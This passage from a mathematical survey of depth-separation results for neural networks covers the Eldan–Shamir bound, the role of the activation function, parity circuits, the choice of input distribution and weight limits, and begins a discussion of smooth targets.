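must then satisfy $|f(z) - h(z)| \le \delta$ at every real $z$, where the constant $c_\sigma \ge 1$ depends only on $\sigma$.

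The lower bound holds for any sum of ridge functions that satisfy the growth condition. Each neuron may therefore have its own activation function, even one chosen with knowledge of the shell target, and a single hidden layer still needs exponentially many neurons to approximate that target. The bound on the width does not depend on the exponent $\kappa$.

The approximation condition matters only for the depth-3 network, whose two hidden layers both approximate functions of one variable. The approximation must hold on the whole line because coordinates drawn from $\mu$ can be arbitrarily large. Eldan and Shamir add that any bound on $w$ polynomial in $a$, $L$ and $1/\delta$ would suffice, though the exponent of $d$ would then be larger than $19/4$.

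### Eight test cases

| Activation | Growth condition | Approximation condition | Does depth 3 beat depth 2 on the shell target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | holds | holds | yes |
| Threshold | holds | holds | yes |
| Sigmoid | holds | holds | yes |
| GELU | holds | holds | yes |
| Identity | holds | fails | no |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | holds | fails | no |
| Exponential | fails | fails | yes |
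| Sine | holds | fails | yes |

For the ReLU, Eldan and Shamir approximate $f$ by a piecewise linear function $h$, which connects the values of $f$ at points spaced $\delta/L$ apart in $[-a, a]$. The slope of $h$ changes only at these points, and a ReLU neuron that switches on at each one, weighted by the change in slope, produces the bend. Each neuron's output is unbounded, but the changes in slope add up to zero, so $h$ is flat beyond $a$. A straight line between two points of $f$ whose inputs differ by $s$ deviates from $f$ by at most $Ls/2$, so a spacing of $2\delta/L$ would also work. That spacing takes at most $aL/\delta + 2$ neurons, which is within the bound $3aL/\delta$ whenever $aL \ge \delta$. When $aL < \delta$, a constant approximates $f$ to within $\delta$.

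This count is the same for all functions with the same Lipschitz constant, so it can be larger than necessary. For example, it is about 2,000 neurons for approximating $\min\{z^2, 100\}$ to within 0.1, but 33 evenly spaced neurons are enough because $z^2$ is smooth.

A sum of threshold neurons is a step function, and fewer than $aL/\delta$ steps suffice. A sigmoid neuron with a large input weight is nearly a step, so the same argument applies. It also applies to any monotonic function with different limits at $-\infty$ and $+\infty$, which Eldan and Shamir trace to a 1993 proof by Chen Debao. Pinkus (1999) listed the common activation functions in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, and all six were of this kind.

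The GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which many language models use, is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It is neither monotonic nor bounded, but it is always within 0.17 of the ReLU. The rescaled neuron $\sigma(\beta z)/\beta$ is therefore within $0.17/\beta$ of the ReLU at every $z$. If $\beta$ is large enough, GELU neurons can replace the ReLUs one for one in the construction above. The same argument works for every activation function at a bounded distance from the ReLU.

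The identity is useless because it makes a network of any depth linear. Polynomials also fail. With $\sigma(z) = z^2$, a depth-2 network computes a polynomial of degree 2, and $d + 1$ neurons can produce all of them, so further width adds nothing. A depth-3 network can compute $\|x\|^4$, which no depth-2 network with this activation can match at any width. But a nonconstant polynomial is unbounded on the line, so it cannot stay close to a function that levels off. Under $\mu$, the probability density of the distance $r$ from the origin falls only like $1/r^2$, so every nonconstant polynomial has infinite squared error, and networks of both depths do no better than a constant.

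The exponential $e^z$ outgrows every power, and a nonconstant sum of exponentials is unbounded on the line, so both conditions fail. The separation survives anyway. A nonconstant depth-2 network of exponentials has infinite squared error under $\mu$, so only constants are left, whatever the width. With two hidden layers the growth can cancel, because $\exp(-e^z)$ is bounded. A neuron in the second hidden layer can compute

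$$y(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{A\varepsilon^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(e^{\varepsilon x_j} + e^{-\varepsilon x_j} - 2\big)\Big),$$

which for small $\varepsilon$ is close to $\exp(-\|x\|^2/A)$ everywhere. Its neighbours can compute $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on. With $A$ of order $d$, a polynomial in $y$ whose degree is polynomial in $d$ then approximates the shell target.

Sine is bounded, so the lower bound applies to it. However, sine fails the approximation condition because any finite sum of sines $h$ nearly repeats itself. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are arbitrarily large shifts $\tau$ for which $h(z + \tau)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $h(z)$ at every $z$. Let $f$ be a tent of height $H$ at $z = 0$ that falls to zero at $\pm a$ and stays there. If $h$ is within $\delta$ of $f$ everywhere, then $h(0) \ge H - \delta$ and $h(z) \le \delta$ for $|z| \ge a$. Since $h$ comes arbitrarily close to $h(0)$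 in that region, $H - \delta \le \delta$. The error is therefore at least $H/2$ for any number of sines, and the constant $H/2$ already achieves this.

On a bounded interval, however, sines approximate Lipschitz functions efficiently, as Fourier series do. An interval of length polynomial in $d$ is enough under $\mu$, because an input falls outside the ball of radius $T$ with probability at most $1.3\sqrt d/T$, and a periodic network of sines has only bounded error there. The depth-3 construction therefore still works with a larger polynomial width, so the approximation condition is sufficient but not necessary for the separation.

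### Parity and the choice of unit

A single sine neuron can compute the parity of $d$ bits. Let $S = x_1 + \dots + x_d$ be the number of 1s. Parity is 1 when $S$ is odd, so it equals $(1 - \cos \pi S)/2$. With threshold neurons, Eldan and Shamir's formula is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1} (-1)^{i+1}\,\sigma\big(S - i + \tfrac12\big).$$

Let $S$ be the number of input bits that are 1. The $i$-th neuron returns 1 when $S$ is at least $i$, and the network adds the neurons' outputs with alternating signs, so $S = 3$ gives $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. For $d$ input bits, $d$ neurons are enough because neuron $d+1$ would never fire. Every neuron takes the same weighted sum $S$ as input, so parity is a ridge function. According to Eldan and Shamir, David Rumelhart and colleagues reported in 1986 that training by backpropagation found this network.

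Suppose the circuit instead computes parity with a layer of AND gates followed by a layer of OR gates, where the AND gates take bits or their negations as inputs. Every AND gate must accept only strings with an odd number of 1s. If a gate ignored some bit, flipping that bit would turn an accepted odd string into an accepted even one. Each gate therefore checks all $d$ bits and accepts a single string, so the circuit needs one gate for each of the $2^{d-1}$ odd strings. At $d = 100$ that is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ gates, compared with 100 threshold neurons. Adding layers reduces the number of gates, but no constant depth makes it polynomial in $d$.

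Hardness therefore depends on the type of unit as well as the depth. A close relative of parity, which counts, modulo 2, the positions at which two strings both have a 1, is hard for threshold units too. Threshold circuits of depth 2 with polynomially bounded weights need more than polynomial width to compute it, while a small depth-3 circuit suffices. Krishnan and Mossel (2026) report in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that, for 0/1 inputs, researchers had proved striking depth separations for circuits of AND and OR gates, but had separated only depth 2 from depth 3 for threshold or ReLU units.

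On 0/1 inputs, the choice of activation can make depth irrelevant. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, point out that with some pathological activation functions a single neuron can compute any Boolean function. For instance, the weights $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{d-1}$ send each string of $d$ bits to a different integer, and $\sigma$ can take any value at each integer, so every function on the $2^d$ strings is a ridge function in this direction. Such a $\sigma$ is bounded and satisfies the growth condition, so Eldan and Shamir's lower bound could not hold for 0/1 inputs. Their theorem can allow so many activations because its input distribution is spread continuously over space.

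### The Maiorov–Pinkus activation

Some activation functions are also unusually powerful on real-valued inputs, but only in networks with a second hidden layer. In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that a certain activation function lets a depth-3 network of fixed size approximate every continuous function on the cube $[0,1]^d$ to any accuracy by changing only its weights. This activation is analytic (it has a convergent power series around every point), strictly increasing and sigmoidal, with limits 0 and 1, so it satisfies both of Eldan and Shamir's conditions.

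*Deep Network Approximation* (2021) describes how to store a list of functions inside the activation function. Some countable list, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients, comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[0,1]$. Suppose that $\sigma$ contains a copy of the $n$-th function on the list between $2n$ and $2n+1$. The neuron $\sigma(z + 2n)$ then reproduces that function, so approximating a continuous function means choosing the right shift. Making $\sigma$ increasing and analytic takes more care. The resulting activation function has no closed form and no efficient algorithm for evaluating it, and *On the approximation by single hidden layer feedforward neural networks* (2017) notes that Maiorov and Pinkus never proposed using it.

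To handle $d$ variables they use Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which states that every continuous function on the cube has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=0}^{2d} G_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d} \psi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

with continuous one-variable functions $G_q$ and $\psi_{q,p}$. The first hidden layer supplies the $\psi_{q,p}$ and the second supplies the $G_q$. There are $d(2d+1)$ inner functions, so one expects about $d^2$ neurons. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) gives much smaller layers, of $3d$ and $6d+3$ units. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, found that such counts include only one of many separate first layers, and that the usual definition gives a number of order $d^2$.

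Cheng and colleagues also showed that the smallest possible number of hidden neurons for $d \ge 2$ is $d + 1$. Their activation is an explicit step function. The $d$ neurons in the first hidden layer round the coordinates to a grid, a weighted sum turns the rounded values into an address, and the one neuron in the second hidden layer looks up the value of $f$ at that address in a single integer. In one version, the integer has about one base-5 digit for each grid point. For $d = 100$, accuracy 0.1 and a function that changes by at most $t$ when no coordinate moves by more than $t$, the grid has $21^{100}$ points, or about $10^{132}$. The length of this one parameter therefore grows exponentially with $d$, which a count of neurons does not show.

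With one hidden layer and $d \ge 2$, no fixed number of neurons can approximate every continuous function on the cube, whatever the activation. Eldan and Shamir's bound quantifies this for the shell target, and it holds for the Maiorov–Pinkus activation as for any other. Lower bounds at greater depth cannot be this general. Any exponential lower bound against depth-3 networks on a bounded region must exclude activations like Maiorov–Pinkus, because about $d^2$ neurons with that activation can approximate every continuous function there.

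### Conditions in later proofs

Safran's hierarchy theorem covers networks of every depth, but only with ReLU activations. A ReLU neuron switches between zero and the identity only on the hyperplane where its input is zero. In a region that none of the first layer's hyperplanes cross, the layer is therefore a linear map plus constants, and Safran merges it into the next layer to get a shallower network. This step fails for a sigmoid, which is not linear on any region.

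Safran's target does not separate depths for threshold networks, because a threshold network of any depth would need exponential width. Threshold units are constant between hyperplanes, so a network of any depth with a narrow first layer is constant on most of the exponentially many small copies that make up the target. Safran knows of no earlier exponential separation between two fixed depths of at least 3 for any standard nonpolynomial activation.

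Safran and colleagues separate depth 3 from depth 2 by turning the shallow network into a threshold circuit, replacing each neuron with a staircase. The number of stairs depends on how much the activation rises and falls. They therefore assume a threshold unit or a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $d$, and in a more general version they let the total rise and fall over an interval grow polynomially with the size of its endpoints. They also limit the weights, and the lookup neuron for 0/1 inputs shows why they need both limits. If straight lines join its values at the integers, its Lipschitz constant is 1 but its weights go up to $2^{d-1}$. Squeezing the activation horizontally by a factor of $2^d$ brings every weight below 1, but the activation can then rise and fall exponentially often within a unit interval. For the depth-3 network, they require good approximation only on a bounded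 interval, because their inputs lie in the unit ball.

In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Yunwei Ren, Zihao Wang and Jason Lee prove a lower bound that does not cover the ReLU. They assume that the activation has bounded first and second derivatives and extends to complex numbers in a strip around the real line, where it grows at most polynomially. They verify the strip condition for tanh, the sigmoid, the GELU and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU, $\ln(1 + e^z)$). Their proof replaces each activation with a low-degree polynomial. The error on an interval falls exponentially with the degree for a function that extends to such a strip, but only in proportion to 1/degree for a function with a kink like the ReLU's.

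Sine meets these conditions on the activation, and a single sine neuron computes parity, which no polynomial of degree below $d$ can approximate usefully on random bits. This does not contradict the theorem, because the parity neuron's weight vector has length of order $\sqrt d$, and Ren, Wang and Lee allow lengths only up to a very small power of $d$.

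## The input distribution and the size of the weights

Eldan and Shamir's lower bound holds for weights of any size and almost any activation function, but only for one input distribution in each dimension. They chose the input density $\varphi^2$ because the Fourier transform of $\varphi$ is exactly zero outside a ball. The resulting inputs do not resemble any ordinary dataset.

Multiplying the density by the area of a sphere of radius $r$ gives the density of the distance from the origin:

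$$p(r) = \frac{d}{r}\,J_{d/2}(2\pi R r)^2.$$

The Bessel function is close to zero until its argument reaches $d/2$. From there on its square averages about $1/\big(\pi\sqrt{z^2 - d^2/4}\big)$ at argument $z$, and integrating this average gives

$$\Pr(\|x\| > T) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{d}{4\pi R T}.$$

At $d = 100$, half the inputs lie within 4.5 of the origin, a fifth lie beyond 10, one in fifty lies beyond 100 and one in five hundred beyond 1,000. The probability of a distance beyond $T$ falls only like $1/T$, so the average distance is infinite. By contrast, the standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 1, puts nearly all its inputs close to distance 10 in 100 dimensions, and the probability of a distance beyond 20 is below $10^{-28}$.

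The target's shells lie in this heavy tail. They start at distance $\alpha\sqrt d$ from the origin, where $\alpha$ is a large constant, while an input's median distance is only about $0.46\sqrt d$. Roughly one input in $10\alpha$ falls between the innermost and outermost shells.

The tube argument requires an input distribution with somewhat heavy tails. A nonzero function and its Fourier transform cannot both vanish outside a bounded region, so if the transform of $\varphi$ does, the inputs must spread over all of space. Their tails must also be heavier than exponential, because if $\varphi$ decayed exponentially, its transform would be analytic and could not vanish on any open region. The tails decay as slowly as $1/T$ because the ball $B$ has a sharp edge, and a smoother transform would give lighter tails.

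### Cutting off the tail

An obvious repair is to discard all inputs beyond some large radius $T$. By the theorem, every narrow depth-2 network has total squared error at least $c$. Discarding inputs removes their contribution to this error, so the repair works if that contribution is small.

If a network's output never exceeds $M$ in absolute value and its mean squared error is at least $c$, then at least $c/2$ of that error comes from inputs inside a ball of radius $T = 2.6\,(M+2)^2\sqrt d/c$. The target lies between $-2$ and $2$, so the squared error at any input is at most $(M+2)^2$. An input falls outside the ball with probability at most $1.3\sqrt d/T$, so inputs outside it contribute at most $1.3\,(M+2)^2\sqrt d/T = c/2$ to the error.

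ReLU networks have no such $M$. Along most rays from the origin, their output eventually grows in proportion to the distance $r$, unless the growth of the neurons cancels exactly. Multiplying the squared output, of order $r^2$, by a density of order $1/r^2$ gives an infinite integral. The neuron $10^{-9}\max\{0, x_1\}$ therefore has infinite squared error under $\mu$, although it is almost zero on any ball of moderate size. The tail alone makes the error of a typical ReLU network infinite, so Eldan and Shamir's bound holds for it. The error outside the tail is finite, and if the tail is removed, the theorem gives no information about that network.

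Flattening every neuron beyond $T$ does not rescue the argument. The flattened network is still a sum of ridge functions, agrees with the original inside the ball, and is bounded. But if the neurons' slopes add up to $S$, the bound is of order $ST$, so the discarded error can be of order $S^2T^2\sqrt d/T$, which grows with $T$. Safran gives the general reason, which is that the tail probability shrinks only polynomially with the cut-off radius, while a network with unrestricted weights can grow arbitrarily fast.

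### Independent coordinates and lighter tails

Venturi and colleagues kept the tube argument but replaced the radial density with a product density, which makes the coordinates independent. They start from a function $\psi$ of one variable whose Fourier transform vanishes outside an interval $[-K, K]$, and give the inputs the density $\prod_j \psi(x_j)^2$. Each neuron's transform then lies in a tube whose cross-section is a cube instead of a ball.

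The product of Eldan and Shamir's one-dimensional densities would correspond to $\psi(x) = \sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$. The proof cannot use it, because the integral of $|\psi|$ is infinite. Venturi and colleagues square this function and take

$$\psi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac32}\,\Big(\frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}\Big)^2,$$

for which $K = 1$ and the integral of $|\psi|$ is $\sqrt{3/2}$. The density of a coordinate now falls like $1/x^4$, and its variance is finite, at $3/(4\pi^2) \approx 0.076$. Every ReLU network therefore has a finite squared error, and the lower bound says something substantial about all of them.

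Their theorem covers targets of the form $\exp\big(2\pi i\, r(\langle v, x\rangle + \langle w, x_+\rangle)\big)$, where $x_+$ is the input after a ReLU on each coordinate. The frequency $r$ must grow polynomially with $d$, and a large enough share $\eta$ of the coordinates must have $r|w_j|$ of order at least $d^2$. For the density above, $\eta$ must satisfy $3 < 4^\eta$, which means it must exceed about 0.79. In the example from the discussion of missing constants, every coordinate meets the condition on $r|w_j|$, so $\eta = 1$ and the ratio $3/4$ gives the factor $(0.75)^d$ in the bound.

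Lighter tails also make the cut-off easier, but they don't remove the difficulty. The part of the squared distance beyond radius $T$ is of order $1/T$, up to a polynomial in $d$, so for networks with total slope at most $S$, cutting off at a radius of order $S^2$ introduces little error. No single radius works for every network, because $S$ has no upper limit.

### Polynomials instead of tubes

A different method works on bounded inputs from the start, at the price of a limit on the weights. Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, took as input a pair of independent, uniformly random points $x$ and $x'$ on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. A network on such pairs receives $2d$ numbers. The target depends only on the inner product of the two points:

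$$F(x, x') = \sin\big(\pi d^3\langle x, x'\rangle\big).$$

Spherical harmonics play the part that waves play in ordinary space. They are polynomials restricted to the sphere, sorted by degree, and $N_{d,n}$ counts the independent ones of degree $n$. If $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ are orthonormal harmonics of degree $n$, the degree-$n$ part of any function of $\langle x, x'\rangle$ is a multiple of

$$h_n(x, x') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{d,n}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{d,n}} Y_i(x)\,Y_i(x'),$$

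which spreads its mass evenly over $N_{d,n}$ products. A neuron depends on $x$ through one direction and on $x'$ through one direction, so its part of degree $n$ in both points is a multiple of a single product. The correlation between that part and $h_n$ is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{N_{d,n}}$.

Let $f(t) = \sin(\pi d^3 t)$, and let $A$ be the root-mean-square distance from $f$ to the nearest polynomial of degree below $n$, when $t$ has the distribution of $\langle x, x'\rangle$. If a depth-2 network has $m$ neurons, each with root-mean-square output at most $M$ (including its output weight), then its squared error is at least

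$$A\Big(A - \frac{2mM}{\sqrt{N_{d,n}}}\Big),$$

apart from a small correction for the constant in the output layer. A fast sine wave is far from every low-degree polynomial, because a polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $k$ times. So $A$ stays above a fixed constant even at $n = d^2$, while $N_{d,n}$ is then larger than $d^{cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

For ReLU networks with weights up to $B$, the size $M$ is at most $B^2(1 + 2\sqrt d)$. Daniely sets $B = 2^d$ and concludes that a squared error of $1/(50e^2\pi^2)$, about $1/3{,}650$, requires width at least $2^{c\,d\log d}$ for some constant $c > 0$. At $d = 100$ his formula gives about $10^{55}$ neurons, provided that $d$ is large enough for his estimate of $A$ to hold.

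With two hidden layers the target is cheap, because two points on the unit sphere satisfy

$$\langle x, x'\rangle = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j + x'_j)^2 - 1.$$

The first hidden layer approximates the squares and the second approximates the sine. The network needs width $16\pi d^5/\epsilon$ and weights up to $2\pi d^3$ to come within $\epsilon$ everywhere.

Daniely's proof takes a few pages and uses only standard facts about harmonics. It also gives a larger exponent than the tube argument, $d\log d$ instead of $d$.

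### Gaussian inputs

Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, carried this method over to standard Gaussian inputs, the most familiar distribution in high dimension. Their target is radial,

$$F(x) = \sin\big(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2\big),$$

and the proof has four steps.

**Sorting by degree.** The Hermite polynomials $h_0 = 1$, $h_1 = t$, $h_2 = t^2 - 1$, $h_3 = t^3 - 3t$ and so on are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The average of $h_m h_n$ is zero for $m \ne n$ and $n!$ for $m = n$. In $d$ dimensions, products of Hermite polynomials, one for each coordinate, are also orthogonal. Every function with finite mean square under the Gaussian is a sum of orthogonal parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the mean squares of the parts add up to that of the whole function. $P_nF$ denotes the degree-$n$ part of $F$, and $\|\cdot\|$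 denotes the root mean square.

The target is radial, so its correlation with a neuron doesn't change when the neuron rotates. This correlation therefore equals the target's correlation with the neuron's average over all rotations. That average is also radial, and averaging removes almost all of the neuron's high-degree part.

In degree 2, the ridge function $\langle v, x\rangle^2 - 1$, for a unit vector $v$, has mean square 2. Averaging it over rotations gives $\|x\|^2/d - 1$, which has mean square $2/d$, a fraction $1/d$ of the original.

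For general $n$, two unit vectors $v$ and $w$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_n(\langle v, x\rangle)\,h_n(\langle w, x\rangle)\big] = n!\,\langle v, w\rangle^n.$$

Letting $w$ run over all directions shows that the fraction left is the average of $\langle v, w\rangle^n$. Call it $K_n$. It is the $n$-th moment of one coordinate of a random point on the sphere, and for even $n$ it comes to

$$K_n = \frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdots(n-1)}{d\,(d+2)\,(d+4)\cdots(d+n-2)}.$$

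For odd $n$ the average is zero. The formula gives $K_2 = 1/d$, as above, and $K_4 = 3/(d(d+2))$. A coordinate of a random point has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so its high powers are very small. The degree-$n$ correlation between a radial function and a neuron is therefore at most $\sqrt{K_n}\,\|P_nF\|$ times the size of the neuron's degree-$n$ part.

**Adding up the neurons.** Let $A$ be the root mean square of all parts of $F$ of degree $n_0$ or more, and let $S$ be a sum of $m$ ridge functions, each with root mean square at most $M$. Discarding the lower degrees can only reduce the error, and $K_n$ decreases along even $n$, so

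$$\|F - S\|^2 \ge A^2 - 2\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\,A\,mM.$$

If the squared error is at most $A^2/2$, rearranging gives

$$m \ge \frac{A}{4M\sqrt{K_{n_0}}}.$$

**Showing that the target has high degree.** A radial polynomial of degree below $n_0$ in $x$ is a polynomial of degree below $n_0/2$ in $t = \|x\|^2/d$. So $A$ is the distance from $\sin(4\pi d^{3/2}t)$ to such polynomials, under the distribution of $t$, which concentrates within about $1/\sqrt d$ of 1. With $n_0 = d$, the sine has about $8d$ half-waves in the interval $1 \pm 1/\sqrt d$, while the polynomial has fewer than $d/2$ zeros. The polynomial keeps one sign between two zeros while the sine alternates, so they have opposite signs on a large share of the half-waves. There the squared error is at least the square of the sine, which keeps $A$ above a constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $d$.

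Together, the steps show that the width must be at least $\frac{c}{4M}2^{d/4}$ for every large even $d$ if the squared error is at most $c^2/2$. A depth-3 ReLU network can reach root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ with width of order $d^{5/2}(d + \log(1/\epsilon))/\epsilon$ and parameters whose magnitudes are of order $d + \log(1/\epsilon)$.

Bortolotto and colleagues checked all their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They used the language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol to help write the formal proofs.

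### The bound at d = 200

In 200 dimensions the squared distance $\|x\|^2$ is typically between 180 and 220, and the target completes about 28 oscillations each time $\|x\|^2$ rises by 1. The interval of $t$ around 1 contains about 1,600 half-waves. A polynomial of degree at most 99 has the wrong sign on at least 699 of them.

Bortolotto and colleagues bound the sphere moment by $K_d \le 2^{-d/2}$, which is $2^{-100}$ here. The constants in their proof give $c \approx 0.08$, so a depth-2 network with a squared error of at most 0.0032 needs at least $2.3 \times 10^{13}/M$ neurons. For scale, a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of about one half.

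To turn $M$ into a weight limit, suppose that no bias, output weight or length of a weight vector exceeds $B$. A ReLU neuron then has root mean square at most $\sqrt2\,B^2$. The depth-3 construction for $\epsilon = 0.05$ has parameters up to about 800, and a depth-2 network with the same limit needs at least 25 million neurons. This bound is unimpressive because the depth-3 network has trillions of neurons as the paper constructs it. A sharper estimate of the interpolation error, from the same proof, reduces the depth-3 network to about 18 million neurons.

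The estimate of $K_d$ is very loose, however. For $n = d$ the product formula simplifies exactly to

$$K_d = 2^{1-d},$$

which is $2^{-199}$ at $d = 200$. With this value the rate improves from $2^{d/4}$ to about $2^{d/2}$, and the same depth-2 network needs at least $2 \times 10^{22}$ neurons. The gap between the two depths is then real at this dimension, at a factor of about $10^{15}$.

### Where the weight limit enters

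The lower bounds of Daniely and of Bortolotto and colleagues weaken as neurons get larger. Doubling every weight and bias multiplies the size of a ReLU neuron by four and divides the width bound by four. Eldan and Shamir's proof has no such factor, because scaling a neuron does not move its mass out of its tube.

The difference comes from one term in the Gaussian proof. Expanding the square gives the target's high-degree mass, minus twice its correlation with the network, plus the network's own high-degree mass. The proof drops the last term, which is valid because that term isn't negative. Suppose the network consists of enormous neurons that almost cancel. Each neuron's correlation with the target is tiny relative to its size, but the neurons are so large that these correlations can add up to a useful amount while the network's output stays moderate. Bounding such a network's error from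 below would require the dropped term.

Only neurons that point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions can cancel like this in a moderately wide network. By the identity for $v$ and $w$, the degree-$n$ parts of two neurons have correlation $\langle v, w\rangle^n$ up to sign, which is below $10^{-9}$ when $n = 200$ and the angle is 26 degrees. When the angle is very small, two neurons with huge weights of opposite sign approximate a derivative with respect to direction, such as $\langle u, x\rangle\,g'(\langle v, x\rangle)$, which is not a ridge function. A proof for unrestricted weights must also account for these limits.

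Large weights can do real work on a bounded region. The softplus function $\sigma(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$ satisfies

$$\frac{4}{h^2}\big(\sigma(hz) + \sigma(-hz) - 2\ln 2\big) \approx z^2 - \frac{h^2z^4}{24}$$

for small $h$. With $h = 0.01$, two neurons and a constant approximate $z^2$ to within 0.05 on $[-10, 10]$, using output weights of 40,000. Halving $h$ divides the error by four and needs no further neurons, only weights four times as large. So a count of neurons alone doesn't limit the accuracy.

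Threshold circuits with $n$ input bits never need weights above $2^{O(n\log n)}$. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar bound, $2^{O(sn\log(sn))}$, on the weights needed by depth-2 sigmoid circuits with $s$ gates. The softplus example shows that no such bound holds for real inputs, since its error keeps shrinking as the weights grow.

An exponential limit on the weights excludes few networks in practice. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about $2^{128}$, so every network stored in that format meets Daniely's condition when $d \geq 128$. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) list reasons why trained networks usually have small weights, such as small initial values and regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training). Safran and colleagues (2024) prove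 a separation inside the unit ball that requires width $\exp(\Omega(d))/\mathrm{poly}(C)$ for weights up to $C$. They add that stable gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to reach exponentially large weights.

Daniely's bound becomes vacuous once the weights exceed roughly $d^{d/4}$. Using a faster sine, $\sin(\pi d^k\langle x, x'\rangle)$ with a larger $k$, extends the bound to larger weights, and a polynomial-width depth-3 network can still approximate the function, but one must know the weight limit before choosing $k$. Eldan and Shamir's lower bound holds for weights of any size.

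Extra layers can also replace large weights. Vardi and Shamir proved that if a depth-$k$ ReLU network of polynomial width, with weights of any size, approximates a function, then so does a network of depth $3k+3$ (9 for $k=2$) with polynomial width and polynomially bounded weights. The target must be polynomially bounded, which rules out trivial cases such as $2^d x_1$. The input distribution must have almost-bounded support, meaning that for any inverse-polynomial $\delta$, all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs lie in a box of polynomial size. The distribution also must not be too concentrated in any one coordinate when the others are fixed.

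### Bounded inputs and unrestricted weights together

| Result | Input distribution | Weights at depth 2 | Width needed at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | radial, tail of order $1/T$ | any size | $c\,e^{cd}$ |
| Daniely | uniform on a pair of unit spheres | up to $2^d$ | $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ |
| Venturi and colleagues | independent coordinates, density falling like $1/x^4$ | any size | of order $(4/3)^d/d^2$ |
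| Safran and colleagues (2024) | inside the unit ball | up to $C$ | $\exp(\Omega(d))/\mathrm{poly}(C)$ |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | standard Gaussian | neurons of size up to $M$ | of order $2^{d/4}/M$ |
| Safran (2026) | uniform on $2^d$ cubes, exponentially far out | any size | $2^d/(2d)$ |

Gaussian inputs can be treated as nearly bounded. A network of $m$ ReLU neurons with weights up to $B$ has output of at most about $mB^2(1 + \|x\|)$, and the probability that $\|x\|$ exceeds $T$ is at most $2^{d/2}e^{-T^2/4}$. For width and weights up to $2^{Cd}$, with $C$ any constant, cutting off the Gaussian at a constant multiple of $\sqrt d$ changes the squared error by a negligible amount. Bounded inputs are therefore no obstacle to a separation when the weights are limited.

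For a decade, it was difficult to prove a depth separation on a bounded region without restricting the parameters. In 2019, Safran and colleagues called this a major open problem.

In August 2026 Safran combined bounded support with weights of any size in the first case of the hierarchy theorem, which separates depth 3 from depth 2. The proof counts the hyperplanes where ReLU neurons switch on, which don't move when the weights grow in proportion. The inputs lie in $2^d$ cubes of side 8, at distances between $2^{cd^3}$ and $2^{Cd^3}$ from the origin for some constants $c$ and $C$. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the distance at $d = 10$ would be about $10^{301}$. Scaling these inputs down to fit in the unit ball would make the target exponentially steep. It remains open whether a separation can hold for unrestricted weights when the support has polynomial radius and the target isn't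 exponentially steep.

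## Smooth targets and constant accuracy

The hard functions in these theorems change value very quickly. Eldan and Shamir's target jumps at the edges of about $d^2$ thin shells, Daniely's is a sine whose frequency grows like $d^3$, and the Gaussian target of Bortolotto and colleagues also varies faster as $d$ grows. In 2019 Safran and colleagues, including Eldan and Shamir, pointed out that the Lipschitz constants of such targets grow polynomially with $d$. The exponential width that these proofs require of depth-2 networks may therefore come from the steepness of the target, and less from the dimension than it seems.

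Depth separation for smooth targets matters for two reasons. Some guarantees in learning theory hold in every dimension only if the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the dimension. Gradient descent also has trouble with rapidly oscillating functions, so a separation that needs them may have little bearing on the networks people train.

### Trading steepness for accuracy or radius

The objection relies on rescaling. Stretching the inputs doesn't change the depth or width a network needs, and neither does multiplying the target by a constant, because the output weights can be multiplied by the same constant.

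Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, that all inputs lie within distance $r$ of the origin, and that every depth-2 network of some width has squared error at least $\epsilon$. Two other targets, both with Lipschitz constant 1, are then hard as well:

- **Flattening.** The target $f(x)/L$, under the same distribution, forces a squared error of at least $\epsilon/L^2$. Multiplying a better network by $L$ would beat the bound for $f$.
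- **Stretching.** The target $f(x/L)$, with every input multiplied by $L$, still forces a squared error of at least $\epsilon$, but the inputs now reach out to distance $rL$.

Neither change makes the task easier or harder. Both leave the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{rL}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

exactly where it was. Safran uses the analogous ratio for networks that must match the target exactly, with the range of the target's values in place of the error.

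For Eldan and Shamir's target, $L$ is of order $d^2$ (after ramps replace the jumps), the shells lie at distances of order $\sqrt d$, and the error is a constant, so $\kappa$ is of order $d^{5/2}$. Shrinking the shells into the unit ball and flattening the target to Lipschitz constant 1 makes the guaranteed squared error of order $d^{-5}$. At $d = 100$ this is $10^{-10}$, and the small constants reduce it further.

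The 2019 paper's radial version of Daniely's function makes the point more vividly. It is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi d^3}\sin\big(2\pi d^3\|x\|^2\big)$$

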